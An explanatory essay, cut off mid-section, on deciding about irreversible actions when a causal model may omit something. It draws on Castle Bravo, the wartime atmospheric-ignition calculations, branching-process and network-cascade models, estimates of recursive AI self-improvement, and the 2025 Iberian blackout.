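# Deciding whether to act when your model of the world may be wrong and a mistake could set off a catastrophic chain reaction

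## The problem: an irreversible action and a model that may leave something out

Some actions cannot be undone, and anyone deciding whether to take one has to predict its results using a model of how the world works. If the model leaves out something important, the prediction may be badly wrong, and calculating more carefully with the same model will not reveal the mistake. The problem is worst when an error could start a process that keeps itself going. Physicists, engineers, economists and philosophers have all worked on parts of the problem, and one of its best-documented examples comes from the history of nuclear testing.

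On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the force of 6 million tons of TNT. They thought anything from 4 to 8 megatons was possible, but the bomb yielded 15. These figures come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives a forecast of 5 to 6 megatons, and a short account by Los Alamos National Laboratory gives 6 to 7, but the yield was far above all of these forecasts.

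### What the designers left out

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its force from fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Bravo's fuel was a solid compound of deuterium and lithium, and the lithium was meant to produce tritium during the explosion. Lithium has two natural isotopes (variants of an element that differ in weight), lithium-6 and lithium-7. Lithium-6 produces tritium when a neutron strikes it, and the designers counted on this. But lithium-6 was scarce, so about 60 percent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they treated as inert. They assumed it would at most absorb a neutron and turn into lithium-8, which takes about a second to break up, far too long to matter in a nuclear explosion.

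But fusion of deuterium with tritium releases very fast neutrons, which can split a lithium-7 nucleus into tritium, helium and a slower neutron. So the part of the lithium that was supposed to be idle also made fuel. Lithium-7 is stable and split only because neutrons hit it, so some accounts are wrong to call this decay, which unstable nuclei undergo on their own. The extra tritium led to more fusion and more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium in the tamper, the heavy jacket around the fuel. Fission in the tamper produced 10 of the 15 megatons.

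That standard explanation may be too simple. In a reply to a reader of *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubted that anyone had simply ignored lithium-7. Los Alamos was already planning to test a bomb that relied mostly on that isotope, so its scientists must have made some estimate of how it would burn, and they expected little from it. In 2024, Los Alamos physicists recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes and concluded that lithium-7 had not added very much to the yield. If they are right, the standard explanation is wrong. Either way, the yield was almost double the top of the range the designers expected.

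### Who was harmed, and what kept the harm finite

*Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014) identifies two failures, the yield and the wind, which carried the fallout over inhabited atolls instead of the open sea. The site made the fallout worse, because a fireball that touches the ground produces far more of it than one that does not, and coral breaks into pieces heavy enough to drop back quickly, while they are still intensely radioactive.

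Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, count about 665 overexposed islanders and call Bravo the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians. On Rongelap, about a hundred nautical miles away, radioactive powder began to fall some five hours after the explosion. According to Brookings, people took it for snow, played in it and ate it. Radiation safety staff later estimated the whole-body dose at 175 rad on Rongelap, 69 on Ailinginae and 14 on Utirik. A few hundred rad in a short time can kill. The fallout also reached 28 American servicemen at a weather station on Rongerik and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One fisherman died within months, though historians still dispute whether the radiation or the medical treatment killed him. Rongelap became uninhabitable, according to the National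 Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024).

An earlier test could have served as a warning. In 1952 the first American hydrogen bomb, Ivy Mike, had also gone off on a coral reef and produced heavy fallout. The wind carried most of it north over open water, but the monitoring stations were on islands to the south. As Wellerstein tells it, many planners therefore believed that Mike had produced very little fallout.

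Lithium-7 made Bravo's explosion larger than expected, but the reaction could use only the fuel inside the bomb, and it stopped when that fuel burned up or blew apart. If the explosion had been able to use the surrounding air or sea as fuel, the amount of material in the bomb would not have limited the damage. Manhattan Project scientists had worried about the air before the first atomic test in 1945, a fear that Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, dismiss as a "red herring". Bravo's designers made a serious error about a bounded process, and it is harder to decide whether to act when the same sort of error might concern an unbounded one.

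### Some definitions

A causal model is an agent's account of what causes what, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. The agent may be a person, a laboratory, a government or a machine, and the model may be a set of equations or little more than a hunch. Every model leaves things out, since one that included everything would be useless. This becomes a problem when the model leaves out something that affects the result.

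An action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone with any resources the agent could spare. The definition includes resources because much damage is reversible in principle. Someone could perhaps strip and replace the soil of an entire atoll, but if nobody can pay for it, the islanders have still lost their home. Irreversible effects can also be too small to require a theory of decision, as when someone breaks an old vase.

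In a chain reaction, each event causes more events of the same kind, as when a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases neutrons that split other nuclei. The reaction becomes a runaway when the events multiply instead of dying out. A cascade is the spread of failure from one part of a connected system to others. For example, when a power line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and some of those fail too. The parts can be of different kinds, so a cascade can spread from electricity to water to hospitals, which makes it harder to describe with a single number than a chain reaction.

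Unawareness, unlike doubt, means having no description of a possibility that matters. Someone who doubts whether a bridge will hold can ask how likely it is to collapse, but if they are unaware of metal fatigue, they can't ask how likely that is. An agent can and usually should suspect that its list of dangers is incomplete, but it still won't know what to add.

### Chance, unknown values and missing ingredients

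"The model is uncertain" can mean three rather different things, and they call for different remedies.

One kind of uncertainty is chance within the model. A forecaster with a good model of the weather may still only be able to say that the wind will turn east on one day in ten. More thought will not reveal what the wind will do tomorrow, but the agent can plan for the odds by moving people out of the way beforehand or by postponing the action. The planners at Bikini did neither, although they had watched the winds turn unfavourable. This is partly why Wellerstein thinks they could have avoided the radiological disaster despite everything they did not know.

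Another kind of uncertainty is an unknown value. The model includes the quantity, such as a reaction rate, but nobody has measured it well. The agent can measure it, or work with a range and check whether the conclusion still holds at the worst value. The yield range of 4 to 8 megatons looks like this kind of uncertainty.

The remaining possibility is a missing ingredient, a process that should be in the model but isn't. A range of values can't account for it, because the model has no quantity to put a range on. On the standard account of Bravo, the scientists left out the splitting of lithium-7 by fast neutrons. If Wellerstein is right, they had considered how lithium-7 would burn but set its contribution too low. In that case, it was an unknown value that they got wrong, and they could have seen the risk by considering a wider range.

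A little notation shows why a missing ingredient is so hard to allow for. Write M for the model and θ for the unknown values in it. A careful analyst works out the chance of a runaway for each possible setting of θ, weights each result by how plausible that setting is, and adds them up:

P(runaway | M) = Σ P(runaway | θ, M) × P(θ | M)

The first term on the right accounts for chance and the second for the unknown values, but neither accounts for the missing ingredient. Every term is conditional on M, so the answer is too, however thorough the sum. The decision depends on P(runaway) without that condition, and deriving it from the conditional probability is a separate problem.

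### When the first error is final

People usually learn what their model left out by seeing its effects. Bravo was the first shot in a series, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive's figures for the later shots show how quickly the testers learned.

| Test, in order | Forecast before Bravo, in megatons (range) | Forecast after Bravo (range) | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | – | 15 |
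| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Yankee | – | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Of the five of these devices with a forecast from before Bravo, only Nectar had a yield within the predicted range. Of the five with a forecast from after Bravo, four did, and the exception, Koon, fizzled because of an unrelated design flaw. Some of the improvement came from widening the ranges to reflect more uncertainty (Union's went from 1–6 to 1–18), which is a legitimate way to improve a forecast. The testers also fired the later shots by radio from a ship and enlarged the exclusion zone to 570,000 square miles.

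This was trial and error working as it should, though it did terrible harm to people who had no say in it. The testers could correct their model because they were still alive on 2 March, with instruments, records and a second bomb. If the error had been a runaway reaction, nobody would have been left to revise the forecast for Romeo. People can act first and correct their model later only if they survive its errors, so any error they would not survive has to be corrected before they act.

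A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose an action carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible error each time someone takes it. The chance of taking it 100 times without that error is about 90 percent, and after 100 clean runs everyone involved will probably regard the action as safe. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of avoiding the error falls to about 37 percent.

Any model might be incomplete, so an agent that refused every irreversible action whose safety rests on a possibly incomplete model would refuse nearly everything. Refusing is also a choice that depends on the model, because the agent uses the same model to predict what will happen if it does nothing. Whatever the model leaves out could make that prediction wrong. Even when it doesn't, refusing deprives people of the action's benefits, and people may die if the action would have rescued them.

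### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, an agent can take an irreversible action now that will save 5,000 lives but might start a runaway chain reaction that would kill all 8 billion people alive. Engineers have studied the danger and estimate in their safety report that the chance of a runaway is one in a billion.

Taken at face value, that figure favours acting. One chance in a billion of 8 billion deaths is an expected loss of 8 lives, against 5,000 saved. The more useful question is how high the chance would have to be before the two sides balanced. Call the benefit B, the loss L and the chance of a runaway p. The expected loss is p × L, and it equals the benefit when

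p = B / L = 5,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000625

That is a break-even probability of 6.25 in ten million, or one in 1.6 million. Acting saves more lives on average than it loses only if the probability is below this.

The calculation assumes that every death counts equally and that a tiny chance of losing everyone is interchangeable with the certain loss of a few, which many people would reject. It also counts only people now alive. Including later generations makes L larger, and if L is a hundred times larger, the break-even probability drops to 6.25 in a billion, not far above the engineers' figure.

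With the original numbers, the break-even probability is 625 times the one in the safety report, so the engineers' estimate could be too low by a factor of 600 and acting would still come out ahead. That may well be enough room if the only worry is a badly measured quantity. But something missing from the model could change the answer by a much larger factor. If the engineers have overlooked a process that can sustain itself, their one-in-a-billion estimate applies to a safer world than the real one, and the true chance could be almost anything.

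## Calculating whether a reaction could sustain itself

The engineers in the worked case put the chance of a runaway at one in a billion. To check a figure like that, it helps to start with a simpler one, how many new events each event in the process causes.

### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new events that each event in a chain reaction causes. If 100 fissions in a lump of uranium lead directly to 90 more, k is 0.9. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections and call it the reproduction number.

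The simplest mathematical model of a chain reaction is a branching process, in which each event causes a random number of further events, independently of all the others. A single starting event causes k events on average. Each of those causes k more, which makes k² in the next generation, then k³, and so on. If k is below 1, the generations shrink, and the average size of the whole chain, counting the first event, is

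1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If k is above 1, the generations grow on average, but a particular chain can still die out because its first few events happen to cause nothing. How often this happens depends on how the number of new events varies around its average. A common assumption is the Poisson distribution, which applies when each event has many separate opportunities to cause another and each opportunity is unlikely to succeed. A start then runs away with a probability s that satisfies

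s = 1 − e^(−ks)

The reasoning behind the formula is that a chain dies out only if every branch growing from its first event dies out too.

| k | Average chain, in events | Chance that one start runs away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.01 | no finite average | 2% |
| 1.02 | no finite average | 3.9% |
| 1.1 | no finite average | 18% |
| 2 | no finite average | 80% |

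The same increase in k lengthens the average chain far more when k is near 1 than when it is well below 1. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.55 takes the average from 2 events to 2.2, but raising it from 0.94 to 0.99 takes the average from 17 to 100.

It is also hard to tell from a few chains whether k is above or below 1. About 38 percent of chains stop at the first event when k = 0.97, and about 36 percent do when k = 1.02. At k = 1.02, a chain has a 96 percent chance of dying out, so someone who tried the process once might well conclude that it was safe. After 18 tries, the odds would be slightly better than even that at least one chain had run away.

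This kind of luck protects people only when a process starts small. A bomb sets off an enormous number of events at once, and any of them can start a chain that survives. With k at 1.02 and just 200 independent starts, the chance that at least one runs away is above 99.9 percent. So whether a nuclear explosion in air would run away depends only on whether k is above 1.

In real processes, k also changes during the reaction. It falls as the fuel runs out, as it did in Castle Bravo. It depends on temperature, density and the size of the region involved, so k may be below 1 under one set of conditions but not under another.

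### Leaving a pathway out of the sum

An event can often cause others through more than one pathway, and k is the sum of the contributions from all of them. An analyst who overlooks a pathway underestimates k by that pathway's contribution.

Suppose the engineers in the worked case calculated k as 0.97, with a standard error of 0.005. The threshold of 1 is six standard errors above that estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the true k is above 1 is about one in a billion, which is the figure in their safety report.

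Suppose the engineers overlooked a pathway that contributes 0.05. The true k is then 1.02, and a chain they expected to average 33 events could instead run away. Even if the action begins with a single event, the chance of catastrophe is about 3.9 percent, which is 39 million times the figure in the report and about 60,000 times the break-even probability. Measuring the known pathways more precisely would only have shrunk the standard error and made the engineers more confident in the wrong answer.

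An analyst can just as easily overlook something that absorbs energy or blocks new events, in which case the true k is lower than the calculated one and the action is safer than it looks. But the two kinds of mistake don't cancel out in a decision, because overestimating k can lead someone to forgo the benefit of acting, while underestimating it may cause a catastrophe.

In 1940, just before the United States began the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, *Scientific American* published J. Harrington's article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". It described a French experiment on a large mass of uranium under water. Nuclear fissions released neutrons that caused further fissions, but the neutrons moved too fast to interact with many nuclei, so the chain dwindled and stopped. The French team cautioned that the chain might stop only in their own arrangement, but Harrington reported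 that most scientists thought it very likely would in general.

They were wrong, and Sandberg's *Don't Worry* gives two reasons the argument failed. Engineers could build a reactor by slowing the neutrons with a moderator, or a bomb by using a material that fast neutrons split readily, such as plutonium. The measurement itself may have been good. But Sandberg argues that strong evidence that something can't happen under known conditions doesn't show that it can't happen under others, particularly when people are trying to change the conditions.

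### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Two years later, a group of physicists had to ask whether an atomic bomb could start a chain reaction outside itself. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the heat of a bomb made enough nuclei fuse, that energy might heat the neighbouring air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

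The fullest early calculation is a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. They compared the energy that a hot region of air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose, because a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more than it loses. The ratio of gains to losses plays the same role as k, but with energy in place of event counts. They reported the inverse, losses divided by gains, and called it the safety factor. When the safety factor is above 1, the region cools and the reaction dies out.

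The rate at which a nitrogen nucleus gains energy depends on how densely the nuclei are packed, how fast they move, how easily they react and how much energy each reaction releases. In 1946 nobody had measured how easily two nitrogen nuclei react. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres). Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure, so they assumed that every collision in which two nuclei touched would produce a reaction, which gave a cross-section of 2 barns.

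The physicists applied the same policy to the energy. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways, and they assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, the yield when the products are magnesium and a helium nucleus. One other reaction releases more, but it is rare, and its energy comes out as gamma rays, which would not help sustain the chain reaction. They also assumed that all the released energy would first heat the nuclei, where it could cause the most further fusion.

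They then looked for pathways they might have missed. Heat over an ocean could raise clouds of steam and bring hydrogen into the air, so they considered reactions between hydrogen nuclei and nitrogen. They also considered whether particles released by fusion could react with fresh nitrogen. For neutrons striking nitrogen, even the peaks in existing measurements were only about an eighth of a barn. They concluded that neither pathway could add much to the 2 barns they had already assumed.

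**Energy lost.** At these temperatures, air is a mixture of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The fast nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons. Whenever a nucleus deflects an electron, the electron gives off radiation called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Cold air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without significantly heating the neighboring air. To calculate the loss, the physicists found the electron temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

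Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Just above a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees, the safety factor fell to about 1.6. Gains would have had to be 60 percent larger, or losses 38 percent smaller, to reach the threshold. The physicists had combined pessimistic assumptions to get this figure, which would otherwise be uncomfortably close to 1 for a calculation about the survival of everyone on Earth. Measurements published in 1976 suggest that the true cross-section probably never reaches 1 barn, and halving the cross-section doubles the safety factor.

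The safety margin is thin only at temperatures that no bomb could produce in enough air. A reaction in a small volume of air would die quickly, because the fast helium nuclei that keep it hot would escape. The physicists estimated that these nuclei would travel about 57 metres through air that hot, where the loose electrons barely slow them, so a sphere of that radius would have to reach the full temperature. Heating the nitrogen nuclei in it to 10 MeV would take the energy from the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first bombs contained a few kilograms to a few tens of kilograms, and the physicists estimated that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the nitrogen. Fusion that produced heavier fragments could sustain itself in a smaller sphere, because those fragments travel less far, but it would release less energy.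 Even then, the required volume was over 1,000 cubic metres.

The reaction also loses energy through a form of Compton scattering, in which hot electrons pass additional energy to radiation that hits them. This loss grows with the fireball, because radiation in a larger one is more likely to hit an electron before it escapes. Making the fireball larger therefore solves one problem for a spreading reaction but creates another. The three physicists expected the scattering loss to quench the burning within a few hundred metres.

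The report's summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, is mostly confident. It describes a self-propagating chain as unlikely at any temperature and as impossible once Compton scattering is taken into account. The physicists were more guarded in the closing paragraphs, where they allowed for a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They added that a reaction confined to a few hundred metres might still be catastrophic worldwide because of its shock and radioactive fallout. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

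I think this is a good way to do such a calculation. They used pessimistic values, which protected the conclusion against errors in the quantities they knew about, and they searched for other reactions, which gave some protection against omissions. The protection wasn't complete, which is presumably why they mentioned other kinds of burning.

Later work supports their conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, asked what it would take for a nuclear detonation to spread indefinitely through an atmosphere or an ocean. They found that neither Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain one under any circumstances. An ocean could do so only if it contained about 20 times as much deuterium as Earth's, and even then it would need a starting explosion of 20 million megatons, more than a million times Castle Bravo. These figures are more informative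 than a simple "no" because they show how far Earth is from conditions in which the reaction could spread.

### What the scientists knew before the Trinity test

The first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Los Alamos report came out a year later, so we can't learn from it what the scientists had calculated when they decided to go ahead.

The best account is probably from Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview published by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Teller raised the danger in 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of Los Alamos, took it seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely".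 Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski, whose much more detailed work, according to Bethe, settled the matter before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on it in 1943.

So the scientists had stopped wondering whether the bomb would destroy the world before they set it off, contrary to popular versions of the story. Enrico Fermi did offer bets on this just before the test, but as a joke. Bethe told Horgan that his own worry that morning was that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail.

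There is some evidence that the earlier argument was weaker than the later one. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July their conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was then promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. Still, one would expect the earlier argument to be weaker, since Bethe's confidence in 1991 rested on decades of nuclear physics that were not available for the decision in 1945.

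### Compton's limit

The best-known number in the story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. In the passage that Inside Science quotes, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work went on.

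Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which looks like a slip in retelling. It makes the probability nine times smaller, enough to reverse the decision in the worked case. With a three-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected loss is 24,000 lives, far more than the 5,000 that acting would save. At one in three million, the expected loss is about 2,700 lives, so acting is the better choice.

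It isn't clear that anyone calculated either probability. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had seen neither his calculation nor Konopinski's. However, AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that Compton never disputed Buck's article, although he lived for another three years. It treats three in a million as the limit Compton probably did accept, and calculates that this meant about 7,000 expected deaths, given the world's population in 1945.

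Both accounts could be partly right. Compton may well have named a limit, and Buck may have been wrong that a calculation produced a number just below it. The 1946 report contains no probability. Its main result is a ratio of energies, and a safety factor of 1.6 can't be converted into one chance in a million, or any other odds, without an estimate of how wrong the inputs might be. Bethe was right about the physics, as far as anyone can now tell. But "simply impossible" assumes that the theory is correct, and in 1945 the scientists also had to ask how far they could trust it.

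### AI research that speeds up AI research

Economists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether progress in artificial intelligence could similarly sustain itself. AI systems now do part of the work of building new AI systems, so a better system can help build a better successor. The answer depends on whether each gain leads to a further gain at least as large.

The closest counterpart of k comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical preprint. His reproduction number is

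R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that gets through testing, human review and other bottlenecks, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the calculated value is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

In Burtsev's basic model, adding computers and researchers speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress is weak evidence that the feedback sustains itself. Slow progress doesn't rule this out, because growth just above the threshold is gradual enough to look like ordinary improvement. Self-amplification can also end when σ rises.

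He also shows how an analyst could miss a pathway by studying one laboratory at a time. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither could sustain the process alone. If each also picks up the other's improvements at a strength of 0.4, the combined number is 1.1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to put real figures into a model of this sort. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

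(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort had also roughly tripled. For the last term they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score, which makes the term 6.5 in the units of their formula. The middle term then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means the feedback sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

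There is almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they made a rough estimate. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models had made them about four times as productive, and the models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. That is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. Multiplying the three terms then gives a little under 0.6, so the authors concluded that the feedback was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be strengthening.

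The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they cite a survey of technical workers in which the reported gains ran from 1.4 to 2 times. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Putting these alternatives into their formula, and leaving everything else alone, gives the following values for the product:

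| Reported gain in productivity | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Published estimates can therefore put the feedback on either side of the threshold. I would not read much into the 1.18, since it combines the most aggressive value for each input, but the calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining reaction.

The calibration also leaves out some pathways. Better AI brings in more revenue, which can buy the computers and data needed to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their theory but not in the estimate, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. Accounting for other omissions could lower the estimate. Research may stall for lack of computing power to run experiments, or AI may become very good at improving only some algorithms, so that progress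 speeds up and then slows as the others limit it. The acceleration might also stay within narrow skills such as coding and mathematics and do little for the wider economy.

In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

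Other estimates differ widely. The futurist and author Ramez Naam, who is much more sceptical, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which is equivalent to a k of only 0.1 to 0.2. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

However, a newer assessment by METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report. METR spent 11 weeks on confidential research, interviews and data about unreleased models at the company. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, but stressed that this share was uncertain. It found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the following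 year.

This is stronger evidence of feedback than the engineers' impressions, but it doesn't show that k is above 1. Even when k is below 1, feedback multiplies the effect of outside inputs by 1 / (1 − k), the same formula that gives the average size of a chain. A k of about 0.4 would be enough to produce the part of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI, assuming there was no feedback at first and growth has since settled down. A k above 1 could also produce that speed-up early on.

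Better measurements would narrow the range, and the companies hold most of the data. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to improvements in models. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish such figures. They could find no data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers, which is one of the inputs they most need.

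## Tracing how one failure spreads through a connected system

In air or uranium, all the nuclei have similar surroundings, so a single average, the multiplication factor, can describe the whole reaction. The parts of a power grid differ, and each affects only certain others. Whether a failure spreads depends on where it starts, which parts rely on the one that failed, and how much extra strain they can take.

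### Failures that pass from neighbour to neighbour

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) proposes a model simple enough to cover both fads and infrastructure failures. In the model, each part of a network fails once a given fraction of its neighbours, the parts it is linked to, have failed.

Suppose a part fails once at least 0.18 of its neighbours have failed. One failed neighbour out of five is 0.2, which is enough, but one out of six is only about 0.17. So parts with five or fewer neighbours fail as soon as one neighbour does, and Watts called these parts vulnerable. A part with 6 to 11 neighbours fails only after two of them have.

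Early in a cascade there are so few failures that hardly any part has two failed neighbours, so the cascade can grow only through vulnerable parts. For a single random failure to be able to spread across a very large network, the network has to satisfy this condition, which *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) gives in slightly different notation:

Σ n(n − 1) × v(n) × P(n) > z

Here P(n) is the share of parts that have n neighbours, v(n) is the share of those that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. A part with n neighbours sits at the end of n links, so a spreading failure is n times as likely to reach it as a part with only one. If the part fails, it exposes its other n − 1 neighbours. Dividing the left side by z gives the average number of new failures that each early failure causes. This is the same multiplication factor as before, now calculated from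 a map of the network.

With a threshold of 0.18 and links placed at random, the formula gives these values:

| Average number of neighbours | New failures per early failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

A system-wide cascade is possible only if the average number of links per part is between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range, the network is in fragments, so a failure can't spread far. Above it, most parts have so many neighbours that losing one has little effect. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) describes the same two limits. Adding links can therefore make a network more dangerous or safer, depending on how many it already has.

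The formula is more reliable when it predicts a system-wide cascade than when it rules one out. It assumes an infinitely large network in which small groups of parts rarely form closed loops. In a real network, two failed parts often share a neighbour and can together cause it to fail even if it isn't vulnerable. Its failure may then spread to another group of vulnerable parts. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) found that in networks of the size Watts simulated, this process can produce system-wide cascades where the formula predicts none.

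### Failures that add load elsewhere

The parts in Watts's model don't carry anything, but a power line does, and when it fails, its load has to go somewhere else. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled this by sending traffic between every pair of points along the shortest route. The load on each part is the amount of traffic that passes through it, and its capacity is its normal load plus a fixed margin:

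capacity = (1 + α) × normal load

When a part fails, its traffic takes other routes. Any part that now has more traffic than it can carry fails too, and this repeats until every surviving part can carry its traffic.

Suppose three identical lines carry 60 megawatts each and can each carry 80. If one fails, the other two must carry 90 each and also fail, even though every line had a third more capacity than it needed. With a capacity of 100 megawatts, both would have survived. A set of N identical parallel lines can survive the loss of one only if α, the spare capacity as a fraction of normal load, is at least 1 / (N − 1), which is 50 percent for three lines and 11 percent for ten. Spare capacity is expensive, so real systems don't have much of it.

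Real networks are also uneven, with a few parts that carry far more than the rest. Motter and Lai found that disabling just one of these parts can set off a large cascade. The damage may also be far from the initial failure. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used the same model to simulate the British high-voltage grid and found that the loss of one line overloaded others a long way off. An engineer who checked only the area around the broken line would have missed those overloads.

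### Networks that depend on each other

Modern power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. After a blackout in Italy in 2003, Buldyrev, Parshani, Paul and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks in which each part relies on a partner in the other, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. If a power station fails, its communication partner fails too. That may split the communication network, and the parts cut off from the main cluster stop working. Their partners in the power network then fail, and the damage goes back and forth until the only parts left are those with a working connection in both networks.

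They found that two random networks linked in this way collapse completely if the average number of links per part falls below about 2.45. For a single network, the limit is 1. The way the collapse happens is also different. In a single random network with an average of c links per part, the share S of parts in the main cluster satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

This has the same form as the earlier equation for the chance that a chain reaction runs away, and as c falls towards 1, S shrinks smoothly to zero. In the paired networks, a part has to belong to the main cluster twice over, so the right-hand side is squared:

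S = (1 − e^(−cS))²

At c = 2.5, about 62 percent of the parts still work, and at 2.46, about 55 percent do. At 2.45, the only solution is zero. As the networks deteriorate, more than half the parts keep working right up to total collapse, so the share still working is a poor indication of how much margin is left.

Buldyrev and colleagues found that interdependent networks are more fragile when some parts have many more connections than others. In a single network, the same unevenness tends to improve resistance to random failures.

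### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Just after 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published a factual report that October and a final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generators disconnecting as voltage rose.

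Some of the energy in an alternating-current grid moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any work. Engineers call this reactive power. Too much of it raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

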